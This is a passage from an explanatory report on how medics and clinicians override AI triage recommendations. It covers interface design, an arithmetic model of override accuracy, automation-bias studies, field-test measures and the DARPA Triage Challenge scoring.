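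Clinicians' training can cover how developers built and tested the model. Displaying those details would take up space that these items need. In Mastrianni and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 19 physicians wanted to see the patient information the model had used, but only three wanted details of its development and only three wanted details of its performance.

Missing information needs to be as visible as abnormal readings. Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge that their display omitted findings that the team had not yet collected. They also noticed that participants were less critical of the findings than of the recommendations. One participant called the findings "pretty objective", but a display can mislead as easily through the facts it emphasizes as through the treatment it recommends.

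They suggest that software could also estimate how likely a missing fact is to change the recommendation and how long it would take to obtain. For the soldier with the arm wound, taking his blood pressure again might take a minute and would probably change nothing, while rolling him over might take 15 seconds and could move him to the immediate group. A medic could act on these estimates more easily than on a 70% confidence score.

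### Refusing in one action

If accepting a recommendation takes one tap and refusing it takes four, a hurried medic will accept some that she doubts. She should be able to refuse by tapping the category she wants instead. Hou and colleagues recommend one-tap confirmation and sensible defaults that users only need to correct. Defaults work well for copying a pulse from a monitor, but a default triage category is riskier because it comes close to delegating the triage decision to the AI.

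One-tap refusal also makes accidental overrides more likely. An "undo" button that stays on the screen for a while handles this better than an "Are you sure?" box, because the medic spends time on it only after making a mistake.

The software can prompt the medic for a reason for a change immediately, later or never. An immediate prompt records the reason while the medic still remembers it. But typing ten reasons at 20 seconds each would take over three minutes, about as long as sorting six or seven casualties with START. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists disliked software that prompted them to justify some of their decisions, because it added steps to their work. A later prompt relies on the medic's memory at the end of a long day. Paramedics told Hou and colleagues that details are already lost between the scene and the hospital because crews have to remember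 them.

If nobody ever records a reason, the next medic can't tell whether her colleague found a wound, distrusted a sensor or made a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to put the override into effect at once, then offer a few one-tap reasons, such as "new finding", "bad reading" and "transport changed". The medic can ignore them and add a reason once the casualty has left. (A later section covers how developers store and use these reasons.)

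### One override in a queue of five

Suppose five casualties are waiting for a truck that has room for two. It leaves at 14:00 and again every two hours. The software ranks the casualties by how much their chance of survival falls if they leave at 16:00 instead of 14:00. It classes the two highest-ranked as immediate and the others as delayed. All the figures are invented.

| Casualty | Survival if he leaves at 14:00 | Survival if he leaves at 16:00 | Loss from waiting | Planned departure |
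|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest wound | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 14:00 |
| Thigh wound with tourniquet | 92% | 82% | 10 points | 14:00 |
| Belly wound | 88% | 81% | 7 points | 16:00 |
| Arm wound, steady pulse | 97% | 95% | 2 points | 16:00 |
| Broken forearm | 99% | 99% | 0 points | 18:00 |

At 13:50, the medic rolls the man with the arm wound over and finds a small hole in his lower back. She overrides "delayed" and marks him immediate, which turns his badge red. If the software places him behind the casualties who were already immediate, he moves from fourth to third but still leaves at 16:00. The screen therefore needs to show departure times as well as ranks, and she needs to be able to assign him to a particular truck.

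She puts him on the 14:00 truck, so one of the two men already on the list has to wait. The software proposes that the man with the thigh wound wait, because he would lose 10 points by waiting and the man with the chest wound would lose 15. The patients with the belly wound and the broken forearm keep their departure times.

Suppose the medic believes that the man with the hole in his back has an 85% chance of survival if he leaves now and 55% if he waits. By her estimate, the swap gains 0.30 expected survivors and loses 0.10, a net gain of 0.20. The software still uses the old estimate for him, so it calculates a gain of 0.02 and a loss of 0.10, a net loss of 0.08. A warning that the override would reduce survival would be based on the estimate she has just rejected. The software should either show in the warning that the new wound isn't included, or let her enter the wound and then recalculate.

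A more useful warning would be "Thigh wound now leaves at 16:00." It reminds her that the man may lose his leg if the tourniquet stays on for two more hours, a risk the survival figures leave out. She can accept the swap, hold back someone else or ask the driver whether a third man could sit in front. Her override stays in force while she decides. The software should require an answer only when a plan is physically impossible, such as one that puts three stretchers in two places. Even then, it can keep her override and prompt her to choose who should wait.

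### How far an override reaches and how long it lasts

The override applies to one man, but what the medic found may matter for others. Perhaps nobody has examined the backs of the men with the belly wound and the broken forearm. The software could list the casualties whose backs nobody has checked. If it marked every casualty with steady readings as immediate, the category would no longer help her choose. Assuming a higher risk for everyone on the list would be an adjustment, and would need the same preview as an edited threshold.

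An override also needs to expire, because the casualty's condition and the available transport will change. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine's military debuts aerial rescue drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian soldier who lost half of his foot and waited two days for evacuation. A drone then carried him to safety in less than 15 minutes. A triage category that a medic chose in the first hour after the injury would have been a poor guide to the soldier's condition on the second day, and the drone's arrival would have changed the evacuation options for everyone waiting near him.

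The expiry can therefore depend on events as well as time. In the queue of five, the override might lapse after 30 minutes, or earlier if someone gives the man blood, his pulse changes sharply or the truck is cancelled. When the override lapses, he should keep his place until someone examines him again, as with an expired risk estimate. If the software silently restored the old recommendation, he would return to the delayed category even though he still had the wound in his back.

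An override that lowers a casualty's urgency needs a shorter time limit than one that raises it. A casualty whom the medic moves from immediate to delayed will wait longer and probably be checked less often, so a mistake may go unnoticed. If the casualty's readings worsen, the software should alert the medic but leave any change of category to her.

Other medics need to see the override too, or one of them may reverse it without knowing why the first medic made it. The entry could read "Immediate, 13:50, hole in lower back, check again by 14:20", and tapping it could show the medic's name and the software's original recommendation. Leading with the finding may also make it easier for medics to disagree with the software, since some participants in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment feared that departing from a recommendation would cause distrust within their team or bring legal trouble.

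An override on one tablet might never reach the tablet at the next aid station if the devices don't exchange data. Dr. Kolesnikov, whom the American College of Surgeons quotes on AI in Ukrainian military medicine, describes built-in AI modules, including some for triage, but no central system that receives all the relevant patient data and makes recommendations. Two medics can also change the same casualty's category while their devices are disconnected. When the devices reconnect, the software should show both entries rather than keep only the later one, because the medic who made the later entry may have known less.

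### Control and willingness to use the software

Letting people change an output may also make them more willing to use the software. People often abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In three studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) gave participants an incentive to forecast well and had them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This preference held even when they could make only very restricted changes.

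This supports giving medics some control, but it also contains a warning for designers. If small changes are enough to win people over, a medic's willingness to use a system doesn't show that she can correct its serious errors. In the queue of five, software that let her move a casualty by only one place might feel adjustable, yet the man with the hole in his back would still leave at 16:00. Participants' better results also don't prove that their changes improved the forecasts, since they may have done better simply by relying more on a good algorithm. (The next section examines whether clinicians' overrides improve decisions.)

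Later work suggests that aversion to algorithms is far from universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and note that many already use algorithms to search the web, choose films and plan travel. The evidence among medical staff is mixed. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI. In their own experiment, participants could disregard but not modify the recommendations, and about a third ignored them. None of these studies let medics change a triage queue, so it is uncertain how much control would persuade a medic to use such software, or whether the effect of that control would last after a serious error.

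### Gloves, noise and darkness

An interface that works at a desk may not work in the field. Hou and colleagues listed the equipment that ambulance crews use and found that almost all of it requires both eyes and hands. They recommend spoken output, with the same information on a screen, so that crews can keep looking at the patient. On a battlefield, gunfire or engine noise may drown out the voice, and a loudspeaker may reveal the medic's position. An earpiece would keep the output from being overheard but make it harder for the medic to hear a casualty breathing. A vibration could prompt the medic to look at the screen when possible.

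Thick or bloody gloves make small buttons unreliable, so the triage categories need large buttons set well apart. A physical button for "immediate" would be easier to find by touch. Voice commands free the hands, but in noise the software may miss the "not" in "not immediate", so it should display the command it recognized and let the medic undo it.

At night, a bright screen reveals the clinician's position and spoils her night vision. Dimming it helps, but colours become hard to tell apart under a red lamp or through night-vision goggles, so each triage category needs a word or shape as well as a colour.

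Before any trial with patients, developers can test each of these features cheaply by having gloved medics enter overrides in a dark, noisy room and counting the errors.

### Lost communications and the paper fallback

A medic may lose her connection because of jamming, or because her own side has ordered radio silence to keep the enemy from locating her transmissions. *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) AI Decision Support System* (Piltiai, 2026) describes a student project in Kyiv that runs on Amazon's cloud, which makes it easier to keep the system available to many users, but only while they can reach the network. One technician told Hou and colleagues that if a device lost its connection in the field, "no one's ever going to take it out again". Hou and colleagues recommend that core functions work offline and that devices exchange data whenever a connection returns.

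Field Care GPT, a chatbot adapted at the University of Pittsburgh for combat casualty care, runs on a powerful laptop without a network connection. Tran (2026), in *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments*, says it draws only on 29 chosen military medical texts. In a pilot test, six expert referees judged its answers to 14 questions from the developers on injuries such as burns, crushed limbs and penetrating wounds. On average, they found 95.2% of the answers acceptable, which corresponds to 80 of 84 judgements if every referee rated every answer. They criticised the wording of two answers and the order of the advice.

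These results are encouraging but preliminary. Fourteen questions are too few to reveal rare, dangerous errors, and Tran co-invented the system. The team has begun a larger study with 200 questions. It has also run the chatbot alongside responders during an exercise in a part of rural California without mobile coverage, and Tran reports that the chatbot gave no inappropriate answers there.

The chatbot took 48 seconds on average to answer, longer than a whole START assessment. It is too slow for the first sorting of casualties but could help a medic who has to look after someone for many hours. The medic would also need a quick way to check its advice, such as a link from each answer to the relevant page of a manual stored on the laptop, which would work without a network.

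Laptops also break and run out of power, so the medic still needs paper. Tech.eu's *Meet the startup digitising battlefield medicine* (2026) describes medics in Ukraine filling in casualty cards by hand in moving ambulances, on damaged roads, while caring for several badly injured soldiers. The cards travel with the patients until someone enters them in a hospital system, which causes delays, transcription errors and gaps. Northeastern University's *Using AI To Save Lives on the Battlefield* describes a project with MIT Lincoln Laboratory to fill in such cards automatically from video and audio of medics at work, and send them ahead to hospital staff. If that succeeds, medics will write less, but they will still need paper cards when the cameras or the connection fail.

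For the man with the hole in his back, the card should carry the same facts as the screen: "Immediate, 13:50, hole in lower back, check by 14:20." The medic also needs a written list of who leaves on which truck, updated whenever the order changes, because she can't copy it from the tablet once it fails. New casualties can go through START or a simple split into urgent and non-urgent until the tablet works again. Someone then has to enter the new casualties, departures and overrides from the paper before anyone follows the tablet's recommendations. Otherwise, it may still show the 13:40 queue and list the man with the hole in his back as delayed.

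## Whether overrides improve decisions

The medic who found the hole in the man's back was right to override the software. But she might also override a correct recommendation because a casualty is screaming, or accept a wrong one because she is exhausted. Whether her overrides help overall depends on how often she does each of these and how often the software is wrong.

### The arithmetic of overriding

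Suppose each casualty has one right category and the software gives it with probability *p*. Three more numbers describe the clinician:

- *w* is the share of right outputs that she overrides.
- *r* is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides.
- *c* is the share of those overridden wrong outputs that she replaces with the right category. She may see that "delayed" is wrong and still choose "expectant" when "immediate" was right.

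The final decision is right if the software was right and she left its output alone, or if the software was wrong and she corrected it:

final accuracy = *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*rc*

Take a medic with *w* = 0.05, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8. In familiar conditions the software is right 90% of the time, and the final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.895. Her overrides have made the decisions slightly worse. After a distribution shift, the software is right only 70% of the time, and the final accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.785, well above what the software achieves alone. The same figures for 1,000 casualties show where the difference comes from:

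| | Familiar conditions | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 900 | 700 |
| Right outputs she spoils | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong outputs she corrects | 40 | 120 |
| Final decisions right | 895 | 785 |

The clinician's habits are the same in both columns, but after the shift the software makes three times as many errors for her to catch. With these rates, her overrides improve accuracy whenever the software is right less than about 89% of the time.

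The formula counts every error equally. If most of the 45 errors introduced by overrides are over-triage, and most of the 40 errors corrected involve bleeding patients whom the software had assigned to wait, the overrides may be worthwhile despite a net loss of five correct decisions per thousand.

It also assumes that *w*, *r* and *c* stay constant when conditions change, but stress may alter them. When casualties arrive faster than the medic can examine them, she may accept more outputs unchecked and reject others on impulse. If *r* falls to 0.25 and *w* rises to 0.15 after conditions change, the final accuracy is 0.655, which is lower than if she never overrode the software.

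Long experience with a good system could also lower *r*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A medic who has used a dependable tool for months may therefore be least watchful when it starts to fail. But a medic who knows that the enemy has a new weapon might become more watchful, so it is hard to predict whether *r* would rise or fall.

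### Accepting wrong advice

A low *r* is automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest recent experiments on it. In the experiment, 259 clinicians in nine US states decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, who were described in written cases drawn from a set of 45 based on real records. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause the condition, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the model made at least one potentially harmful prediction.

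For the conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Giving or withholding a treatment is a yes-or-no choice, so anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer, and *c* is 1. The 50% is then a rough estimate of *r*, slightly too high because about one in nine of the predictions for these conditions was correct. Showing the predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar loss, over 11 points, in an earlier experiment by the same group in which the model was systematically biased.

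Wrong advice did far more damage in a study of breast X-rays by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes the study in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so the supposed AI was right 70% of the time. The last column below applies the override formula to those 40 images.

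| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. The middle column gives *rc* directly, since a radiologist had to both reject the wrong category and find the right one. For the inexperienced group, *rc* is half the 0.4 assumed for the medic. But the researchers had deliberately built up the radiologists' trust, and a hospital would hopefully not keep a product that was wrong on 30% of images.

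Language models also give fluent arguments for their recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, under a protocol titled *Trust or Verify?*. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had planted. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because the comparison group received good advice rather than none, the gap between the groups includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

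Rates of automation bias are hard to compare across studies because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's, correcting an error in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but that total includes the many assessments in which the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. The rate must be higher among only those assessments in which the AI wrongly contradicted the expert.

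Some researchers suspect that experiments exaggerate automation bias by using people who don't care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their jobs, and strongest among online workers paid to finish quickly. But relevance to the job doesn't always remove the bias. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment showed it when treating a condition they commonly see, and Dratsch's radiologists showed it when reading mammograms.

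Clinicians sometimes reject wrong advice for good reasons. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared. The charge nurse acted on the alert at once. Hart questioned it because the patient was on dialysis, and the usual fluids for sepsis can harm someone whose kidneys can't remove them. He had to contradict a colleague's instruction as well as the software, which may be harder than overriding the software alone.

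### Refusing right advice

There is less evidence about *w*, because researchers have planted wrong advice far more often than they have counted refusals of right advice. In the mammography table, radiologists gave a different category about one time in five even when the suggestion was right, four times the rate assumed for the medic. Most outputs are right, so a small change in *w* can matter a lot. If the medic refused right outputs one time in five, with *r* and *c* unchanged, her overrides would lower accuracy from 0.90 to 0.76 in familiar conditions and from 0.70 to 0.68 after the shift.

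Kahn and colleagues provide the closest military evidence, though it isn't medical. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took a survey in which they identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. By comparing answers before and after the advice, they measured how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. They found that the cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public and that their trust in the algorithm was closer to what was warranted.

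Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have done better because of their training, but acknowledge that their design can't prove it. People who choose and gain entry to a military academy differ from others their age in many ways. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those participants spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and faced no danger.

Overriding a system that is right can do serious harm. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

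Doctors also leave good advice unused. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. In the emergency-care experiment from the previous section, clinicians left many wrong answers unchanged after a correct recommendation appeared. Some of them may never have read the advice, which has the same effect in the formula as refusing it.

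### Replacing a wrong output with a right one

An override helps only if the clinician's own category is right, and triage without software is often wrong. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments where nurses used the Emergency Severity Index, the standard five-level American scale. Compared with what each patient turned out to need, nurses rated 28.9% of visits too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. They put only about two thirds of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention in the most urgent group.

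Nurses were right about 68% of the time over all visits. They might do worse on the cases that software gets wrong, since those are probably the confusing ones, and an assumed *c* of 0.8 may be optimistic for a five-level scale. With *c* at 0.6, the medic's final accuracy after the shift would be 0.755, so her overrides would still help, but less. Sorting people into two groups is easier for a medic, because rejecting one group leaves only the other.

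Clinicians' errors also affect some groups of patients more than others. In the same audit, nurses under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients. Overrides could reintroduce such a disparity if the model is even-handed or reduce it if the model is biased, and the overall accuracy figure would not show either effect.

Nover and others (2025), as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, compared triage nurses with a model at predicting whether the same patients would be admitted to hospital. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's gave no improvement, which suggests that the nurses knew little about likely admission that was not already in the records. But admission depends partly on information that computers record well, such as age and medical history. A triage nurse's advantage ought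 to lie in what she can see and feel, and this ought to be even more true of a combat medic.

### AI-informed triage in three emergency departments

These experiments all isolate one part of the override formula. Taylor and colleagues studied the whole process with real patients in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), which quotes the paper at length, the evaluation covered 176,648 patients at three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States between 2020 and 2023.

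The tool was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical history and mode of arrival to propose a level on the Emergency Severity Index, and it gave a short written reason. Nurses recorded whether they agreed and then assigned their own level. The researchers compared periods before and after the departments introduced the tool.

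Nurses with the tool were better at identifying patients who later died in the hospital or went to intensive care. They also spread patients more widely across the scale, assigning nearly 50% more to the two least urgent levels, almost 20% fewer to the middle level, and almost 9% fewer to the urgent group. Average time to discharge fell by as much as 82 minutes, and high-acuity patients waited over two hours less for transfer to critical care.

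Triage identified more of the critical patients while labelling fewer patients urgent. This is a desirable result because over-triage fell without a rise in the most dangerous errors. However, the study's design limits how much of the improvement can be credited to the tool. The study had no comparison departments without the tool, and patients, staffing and crowding all change with the seasons and changed a great deal between 2020 and 2023. Taylor and colleagues also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it is unknown whether patients recovered better.

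The nurses who most often agreed with the tool generally outperformed the tool alone, while those who least often agreed with it did worse than the tool on every measure. Taylor and colleagues caution that the nurses with high agreement may simply have been more skilled, and better at telling when the tool was right, so the result doesn't show that nurses should agree more often.

The override formula shows why an agreement rate can't settle the matter. A clinician agrees with right outputs at the rate 1 − *w* and with wrong ones at the rate 1 − *r*, so

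agreement = *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose two nurses use a tool that is right 90% of the time. The first overrides 5% of its correct recommendations (*w* = 0.05) and 50% of its wrong ones (*r* = 0.5). The second overrides 10% of the correct ones (*w* = 0.10) and 5% of the wrong ones (*r* = 0.05). When they override a wrong recommendation, both choose the right answer 80% of the time (*c* = 0.8). Both agree with the tool in 90.5% of cases, but the first nurse's final accuracy is 89.5% and the second's is only 81.4%. If a manager told both to agree more often, the first nurse's accuracy would fall if she responded by overlooking errors she now catches. Judging a nurse's overrides therefore requires sorting them by whether the tool was right in each case.

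Still, the nurses who agreed most with the tool outperformed it, so their overrides must have corrected more errors than they introduced. Some overrides in those three departments therefore improved triage, which none of the experiments with written cases can show. Taylor and colleagues conclude that keeping human decisions in the process is critical.

Most research on triage software concerns *p* alone. Ashour and colleagues' systematic review included 27 studies of AI, remote triage and related tools. In four of them, an AI model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage. The models varied widely, and the review's 95% prediction interval for the AUC in a new setting is 0.803 to 0.922. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as low in only one of the 14 prediction-model studies, high in six and unclear in seven, mostly because of how researchers had analysed and validated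 the models.

Ashour and colleagues state that a higher AUC doesn't establish that clinicians will make better decisions with the model. The review includes little evidence from actual use. The reviewers call a study by Hinson and others important real-world evidence on AI-assisted triage at several sites, but they rate its risk of bias as serious because, like Taylor's study, it compared periods before and after the tool was introduced without a control group. The only randomised trial in the review tested remote triage, not an AI model. None of the 27 studies took place on a battlefield, and the reviewers excluded studies that used only simulation, although researchers usually have to rely on simulation to study mass casualties.

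### What the remedies achieve

A good remedy raises *r* more than it raises *w*. Making clinicians suspicious of everything raises both. In the medic's case, with software that is right 90% of the time, it takes more than eleven extra points of *r* to make up for the accuracy lost with each extra point of *w*.

Training, usually the first remedy proposed, did not eliminate bias in the Pakistani trial. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because every participant took the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

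Practice on planted errors is more specific than a course, but the argument for it is indirect. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that steady accuracy makes people complacent. If so, occasional errors in drills could keep medics alert, and an instructor could tell each medic which ones she had missed. But none of the trials described here assigned some clinicians to practise on planted errors and others not to. Too many errors might also teach medics to distrust a system that is usually right, so instructors would have to count the times medics wrongly rejected the system's advice as well as the errors they missed.

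Having clinicians record their own judgement first has better evidence behind it, though the evidence doesn't favour it over showing them the AI's opinion first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and others in which AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Physicians did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that physicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's, and still abandoned 38 correct answers. Recording a judgement first therefore doesn't prevent automation bias, and it takes the medic time. It most clearly benefits researchers and instructors, who can see when the software changed the medic's mind.

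Explanations of AI predictions have a small measured effect. In Jabbour and colleagues' earlier experiment, biased predictions lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points with an explanation and over 11 without. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. According to the review, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is hard to check. This favours a triage screen that shows facts the medic can verify in seconds, such as "back not examined", over one that explains how the model produced its recommendation.

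Confidence displays are meant to direct clinicians' attention to doubtful outputs. A fair test has to mix right and wrong advice, because a warning that lowers trust in everything would look successful if all the advice were wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with such a mix, in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, three of them with planted errors.

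Software can also hide its doubtful outputs, as Jabbour and colleagues tested in a study of 259 clinicians. For 134 of them, the screen replaced the predictions most likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you". This restored some of the accuracy lost to wrong predictions. But clinicians missed significantly more conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Although they had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the condition, many seem to have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have it.

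In triage, that error would be under-triage, which is usually the more dangerous kind. This complicates the case for software that abstains when it is unsure whether a casualty is bleeding. Showing the medic a prompt to examine the casualty's belly may work better than showing a blank, since it gives her something to do, but the experiment didn't test this, and its participants had no patient to examine. The experiment also tested the method under favorable conditions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they caught every wrong one, whereas real software would miss some.

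The one-tap override described in the previous section is the best-supported change to the screen, and it is inexpensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they held a favourable view of AI. The participants were not treating patients, but tired medics would probably be no more willing to do extra work.

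### From hospitals to combat

The direction of these effects probably carries over to combat, but the sizes may not. Clinicians in the experiments get one patient at a time, in a quiet, safe place. The closest test of stress is the time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Experts gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without it, but their estimates were less accurate when they were hurried. A time limit in a laboratory is much milder than an ambush, so this is only weak evidence that *r* would hold steady in combat. The Vincennes crew's mistake suggests that danger may raise *w* as well.

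Combat medics also differ from emergency nurses in experience. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists caught wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. An emergency nurse triages patients every day and later hears what was wrong with many of them. A combat medic may see only a few mass-casualty incidents in a whole career, and rarely learns whether she was right. In this respect she resembles the inexperienced radiologists, who would have done better to follow the suggestions than to override them.

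Unlike the radiologists and the physicians with written cases, who had roughly the same information as the AI, the medic can roll a casualty over and find a wound that no sensor has detected. Overrides based on such new evidence should be right far more often than those based on a different reading of the same pulse and blood pressure. How often she can examine casualties this way depends on whether she is under fire.

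Hospital studies also score each decision separately, but a medic's patients compete for places on the same vehicles. In an emergency department, a nurse who wrongly raises one patient's level adds a little to everybody else's wait. If the truck has two places, a medic who wrongly marks one man immediate may leave a bleeding man behind until 16:00, which the formula would count as one error. But a wrong category harms nobody if the patient would have left on the same truck anyway.

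## Field tests, override records and updates

Researchers can test how well medics use triage software as conditions change by staging a mass-casualty incident and introducing problems partway through, such as a truck breakdown or a second explosion. Hospital studies can't test this. If nothing changes during the exercise, a list written at the start would work as well as adjustable software.

### What a test has to change

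An exercise for an adjustable system could include these changes:

| Change during the exercise | Right response |
|---|---|
| One of two trucks breaks down | Enter the new count and work out a new departure order |
| Twelve more casualties arrive | Sort them and compare them with everyone still waiting |
| A blood-pressure cuff starts reading 20 points too high | Notice the fault, measure by hand and recheck anyone whom the false readings cleared |
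| Enemy drones close the road for three hours | Enter the delay and plan longer care for those who stay |
| An officer orders the medic to treat soldiers who can fight again first | Keep the current goal until the people with authority confirm the change |

Some messages should not change a team's decisions. In the earlier example, an immediate casualty gets the first place whether one ambulance comes or two. A team that reorders its queue after every radio call may look adaptable but make worse decisions.

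The same medics should work through matched scenarios using START on paper, software with locked settings and software they can adjust, in random order. Adding a version that allows overrides but not adjustments would show which of the two helps.

### Four measures

Field tests should measure how long it takes to correct the queue, starting when the medic receives new information. Starting when she types it in would leave out the time she spends finding the right screen.

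Correcting an error faster doesn't always save more people. In the ambulance example, the medic who planned for two vehicles but got only one can still reach the best total, 2.25 expected survivors, if she corrects the order at any time before the second trip, which leaves an hour after the first. If she corrects it after that, the total is 1.85, the same as if she had never corrected it. Researchers therefore need to report expected survivors as well as the time taken to make the correction.

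To calculate expected survivors, researchers have to give every simulated casualty a survival curve before the exercise. The curves are only estimates, so researchers should repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of curves.

The other two measures are the share of harmful recommendations that medics accept and the share of correct ones that they refuse. A single exercise gives a rough estimate of either. For example, if medics accept 10 of 20 harmful recommendations, the true rate could be from 27% to 73%.

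### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA's Triage Challenge, a three-year prize competition, ended in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. In its systems competition, teams sent drones and ground robots to assess casualties played by actors and manikins. (Rusiecki and colleagues built their Bayesian network for this competition.) DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set four component tests, called gates:

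- finding casualties within 15 minutes
- sorting casualties at known locations within five minutes
- identifying injuries, alertness and evacuation priority
- measuring heart rate to within five beats a minute and breathing to within three breaths a minute, without touching the casualty.

The sorting gate rewards speed heavily. The scorers count right and wrong categories every five seconds:

score = 100 × (sum of right − 0.5 × wrong over all intervals) ÷ (casualties × intervals)

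With ten casualties, a team that reports on all of them after one minute and gets eight right scores 56, while a team that takes three minutes and gets all ten right scores 40. Rewarding speed suits the first minutes of an incident, when a rough answer can help a medic reach someone who is bleeding. But teams can't revise a report in this gate, so they earn nothing for correcting a mistake.

The four best teams qualified for runs with medics. Each team's drones had a ten-minute head start. Then the medics entered with a phone or tablet showing the drones' findings, and the simulated casualties began to worsen or, with treatment, improve. Medics had a set time to save each casualty with a life-threatening injury.

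| Part of the score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treat in time | 20 |
| Fast, accurate location by the machines | 25 |
| Fast, accurate first triage by the machines | 25 |
| Correct evacuation priorities | 15 |
| Correct choices for the first evacuation vehicles | 15 |
| Bonus if the machines run without human control for at least 60% of the time | 15 |

Timely treatment made up only 20 of the 115 points in this part of the competition, although DARPA describes it in its list of winners as a contest for the most lives saved.

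RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the top prize of $1.5 million. Herschbach (2026) lists three scenarios: a military compound, a neighbourhood after a tornado and an attack on critical infrastructure. RoboScout's drones and four-legged robots carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones. The team's software combines their observations into an estimate of each casualty's condition and marks the casualty with a coloured pin on the medics' tablets.

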